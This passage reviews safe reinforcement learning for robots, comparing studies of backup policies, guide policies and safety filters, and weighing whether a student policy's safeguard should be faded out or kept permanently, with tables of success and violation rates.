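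After an intervention, the backup policy brings the robot to safety, but for learning, the student's episode ends at the intervention with a reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every safe state has at least one permitted action, because the least risky action can't be riskier than the backup policy's choice. A student that always chooses permitted actions earns at least zero from then on, which is better than the −1 it would get for an intervention, so the best policy in this modified task never needs one. If some states had no permitted action, the student might still enter them, because the rewards it collected on the way could outweigh the penalty.

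From this, Wagener and colleagues derive a guarantee for the student without its teacher:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $P(\text{unsafe})$ is a discounted probability, which gives less weight to later failures. The first term on the right is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting position. The number $\sigma$ allows for underestimates of this risk, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the student's return and the best possible return in the modified task.

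With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.0001 adds one percentage point to the bound. A gap $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds another, and since returns can be as high as 100, this gap is one part in 10,000 of the maximum return. A designer can rarely show that a neural network is that close to the best policy, so the supervised test is a more practical way to get an actual figure.

The mathematics does show why a large penalty helps. With a penalty of size $R$ instead of 1, the last term becomes $\varepsilon/R$, so a penalty of 100 makes the student's imperfection count for a hundredth as much. But the student may lose more reward if the best policy for the original task passes through situations in which the teacher would step in. For $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the bound on this loss.

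In one of their experiments, the student was a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, which had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the teacher used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. Its students had no violations in training but were consistently unsafe in deployment. Other versions looked several steps ahead, and their students were consistently safe in deployment. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule triggered interventions too late, in states where every available action was already forbidden.

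### A guide that gives up control

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), the teacher is a second policy, the guide. It trains first, in a simulator or laboratory where violations do no harm. It doesn't know the student's task and gets a reward only for moving around while keeping its cost within a limit. The student then learns the real task with the reward

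$$r'_t = r_t + \beta \log \pi^{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi^{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the guide would choose the student's action. With a small set of possible actions, one that the guide chooses half the time costs the student about $0.7\beta$, and one that it chooses once in a hundred times costs $4.6\beta$. The weight $\beta$ is the multiplier from the Lagrangian method, so a student that stays below the cost limit gradually becomes free to ignore the guide.

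The guide can also take control, and Yang, Simão and colleagues compared two ways of dividing control between guide and student. Under control-switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode as soon as the student incurs a cost. Linear decay reduces the guide's share of control at a constant rate, whatever the student does. The researchers trained ten students per method in each of three Safety Gym environments and tested each student alone for 100 episodes after every round of training.

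With control-switch, costs stayed within the limit throughout training, and the students were also safe when tested alone. With linear decay, training was unsafe in two of the environments. EGPO, a competing method, used an expert that could already do the task. It was as safe as control-switch during training, but its students were not safe when tested alone.

Further comparisons suggest that students need to practise with their own actions. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training. Control-switch combines the two by having the guide take over after the first cost, so it only suits dangers that the robot can survive. For the stairwell robot, the first cost would be the fall itself. The method also assumes that the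 same actions are dangerous in the laboratory and in the real task.

### Switching off a safety filter

Researchers can measure dependence more directly with safety filters, by testing the same student with the filter on and off. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter based on a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary. If $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the filter limits the speed towards that obstacle to $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 m/s, and one 10 cm away at up to 0.2 m/s. If the student proposes a faster approach, the filter makes the smallest change that meets the limit.

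Some of their students also received a penalty that grew with the sizes of the violation and the correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of training "filter-aware", because the student learns to propose safe actions itself.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 students on three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to approach another one slowly enough, and the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened with decreasing distance. The table compares success rates from both studies:

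| Task | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation among obstacles | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

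In the navigation task, students that trained with neither the filter nor the penalty succeeded in 51.4% of tests, and students that trained with only the filter did worse than that once it was removed. Students that trained with only the penalty succeeded in 91.9%, almost the same as those that trained with both. The penalty seems to account for most of the students' ability to succeed without the filter, while the filter prevented collisions in training and made learning faster. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, with a success rate of 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone.

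The docking results are less consistent, perhaps partly because the penalty was small. A student lost 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened and gained 1 point for docking, so interventions on all 1,000 steps of the longest possible episode would only have cancelled the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes. In a third task, balancing a pendulum, students succeeded every time with or without the filter.

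Hamilton and colleagues conclude that students "sometimes" come to depend on the filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. If one student performs reliably without the filter, that is therefore only weak evidence that another will, even with identical settings. Filters that handed over to a backup controller at the last moment worked better than filters that made small corrections earlier, probably because they left the student more room to explore. The most reliable students overall were trained with no filter, only a penalty for actual violations. In a simulator, where violations do no harm, that may be the best choice.

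Penalties also reduced reliance on the filter in a larger set of algorithms. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of learning from filtered actions, using five algorithms with ten seeds each. On a simulated drone, the students penalized for each altered action had the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The paper measures the share of steps on which the filter acts, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to withdraw the filter is the share of episodes with at least one intervention, which can be much higher. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being altered, a 200-step episode has an 87% chance of containing at least one intervention.

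### Fading the filter out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared switching a filter off suddenly with fading it out. Their students learned six grid-world tasks in which they could observe only part of their surroundings. The filter removed unsafe actions from the student's options, and for this it needed to know which transitions were possible but not how likely they were. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the researchers either switched the filter off or began to lower the probability that it was active. These are the numbers of violations, with at most one per episode, averaged over the six tasks:

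| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always present | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Students whose filter was switched off suddenly committed all 1,867 of their violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, failing in almost half of them. The filter had blocked unsafe actions without giving the students any reason to avoid them. When the filter was faded out instead, students occasionally carried out an unsafe action and were penalised for it, while the filter still blocked most of the others.

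However, the 27 violations were real, and on the stairwell robot each would be a fall. A designer could get the benefit of fading without the falls by fading out a cautious filter while keeping a last-moment reset in place. The designer could then count the resets to see how the student copes as the filter disappears.

The fade followed a timetable, as did the linear decay that failed in Yang, Simão and colleagues' experiments. It may have worked here because the tasks were small and the filter had already taught the student how to reach the goal. A designer who can't rely on these conditions should tie each reduction in help to the student's recent rescue rate and reverse it if the rate rises.

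Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it in the real world without the filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have sent it into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where a robot without the safety training caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations without a failure count, so they show that the transfer is possible but not how often it fails. The researchers also removed the filter before the robot ever moved in the real world, so they didn't test withdrawing a teacher that had been protecting a physical robot.

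### The case for leaving the safeguard on

Many researchers would not withdraw the safeguard at all. Saunders and colleagues kept their Blocker on permanently, and Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery controller also stays on after training. Results on filters support this choice. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, students without a filter still had violations after learning levelled off, and Carr and colleagues' students had a few even after a careful fade-out. Such rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, since showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a failure. A filter that stops the robot at the edge also still works when the robot's policy or goal changes.

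A permanent filter doesn't necessarily limit what the student can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a student can explore freely inside the safe region while the filter keeps it from leaving, and still find the best policy that respects the safety constraint. But this result doesn't help if the filter also blocks safe actions. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a vehicle had to reach its goal before its battery ran out. The filter kept sending it back to recharge, so when episodes were very short, students without a filter did better by taking a risk.

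A student may even perform better because it can rely on the filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication. With the safeguard, the controllers could wait between 1.3 and 1.8 times as long on average as controllers that had neither the safeguard nor its penalty. This dependence is useful if the designer will never remove the filter.

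If the filter stays, the student should train with it. A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the two can work against each other. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the resulting chattering (rapid switching between actions) in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone. They found that including the filter in training improved performance because the controller learned to account for it.

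Turchetta and colleagues assume that the teacher can't intervene after training, and give the example of a motion capture system that prevents collisions in a laboratory. They argue that any safety controller practical enough for deployment would probably be part of the robot from the start, so the robot wouldn't need a separate teacher. For the stairwell robot, an edge sensor that cuts power to the wheels can stay on the robot permanently, but an overhead camera or a person standing by the stairs can't be present in every building it enters.

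Limited sensing or computing power can also rule out a filter. Wagener and colleagues mention teachers whose planning is too demanding for the deployed robot. Yang, Werner and colleagues point out that a humanoid must react within milliseconds, with little computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. In their stair-climbing task, the filter used the distance to the next step, which the simulator supplied. The real robot climbed without seeing the stairs, sensing only its own body.

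Training the student to act safely without the filter is still worthwhile when the filter stays, because filters break. Suppose the edge sensor fails in a random 1% of episodes. A student that would fall in 60% of episodes without the filter then falls in 0.6% of all episodes, or about one in 170, while a student that would fall in only 0.5% without it falls in one in 20,000. Keeping the filter and training a student that rarely needs it is therefore much safer than relying on either one alone.

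### Signs that the teacher is leaving too early

The clearest warning is that the robot needs few rescues under soft resets but suddenly needs many more when the teacher switches to hard ones. It has probably learned to use the soft resets as part of its route, and the designer should continue with hard resets until the rescue rate falls again.

A falling rescue rate can also mislead, because a robot that stays by the door never needs a rescue. The tester therefore has to check how often the robot reaches the goal. Where rescues happen matters too. A few scattered rescues may be due to slipping wheels, but if most happen at the same corner, the robot has a habit that will take it over the edge there.

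Large differences between students, or between successive versions of one student, mean that the training method doesn't yet produce independence reliably. The same is true if the penalty for rescues is still fluctuating when training ends. A large gap in simulation between results with and without the teacher is a reason not to withdraw the teacher from the real robot.

The last sign, a higher rate of entering the former trigger zone, appears only after the teacher is withdrawn. The designer can compare this rate with the supervised test if the robot still records each entry. Suppose the test supported a rate below 1%, but the robot enters the zone in five of its first 100 episodes without the teacher. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of five or more such episodes is less than one in 200. Something has probably changed, perhaps the floor or the way the robot behaves without its harness,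 and the designer should bring the teacher back before the robot falls.
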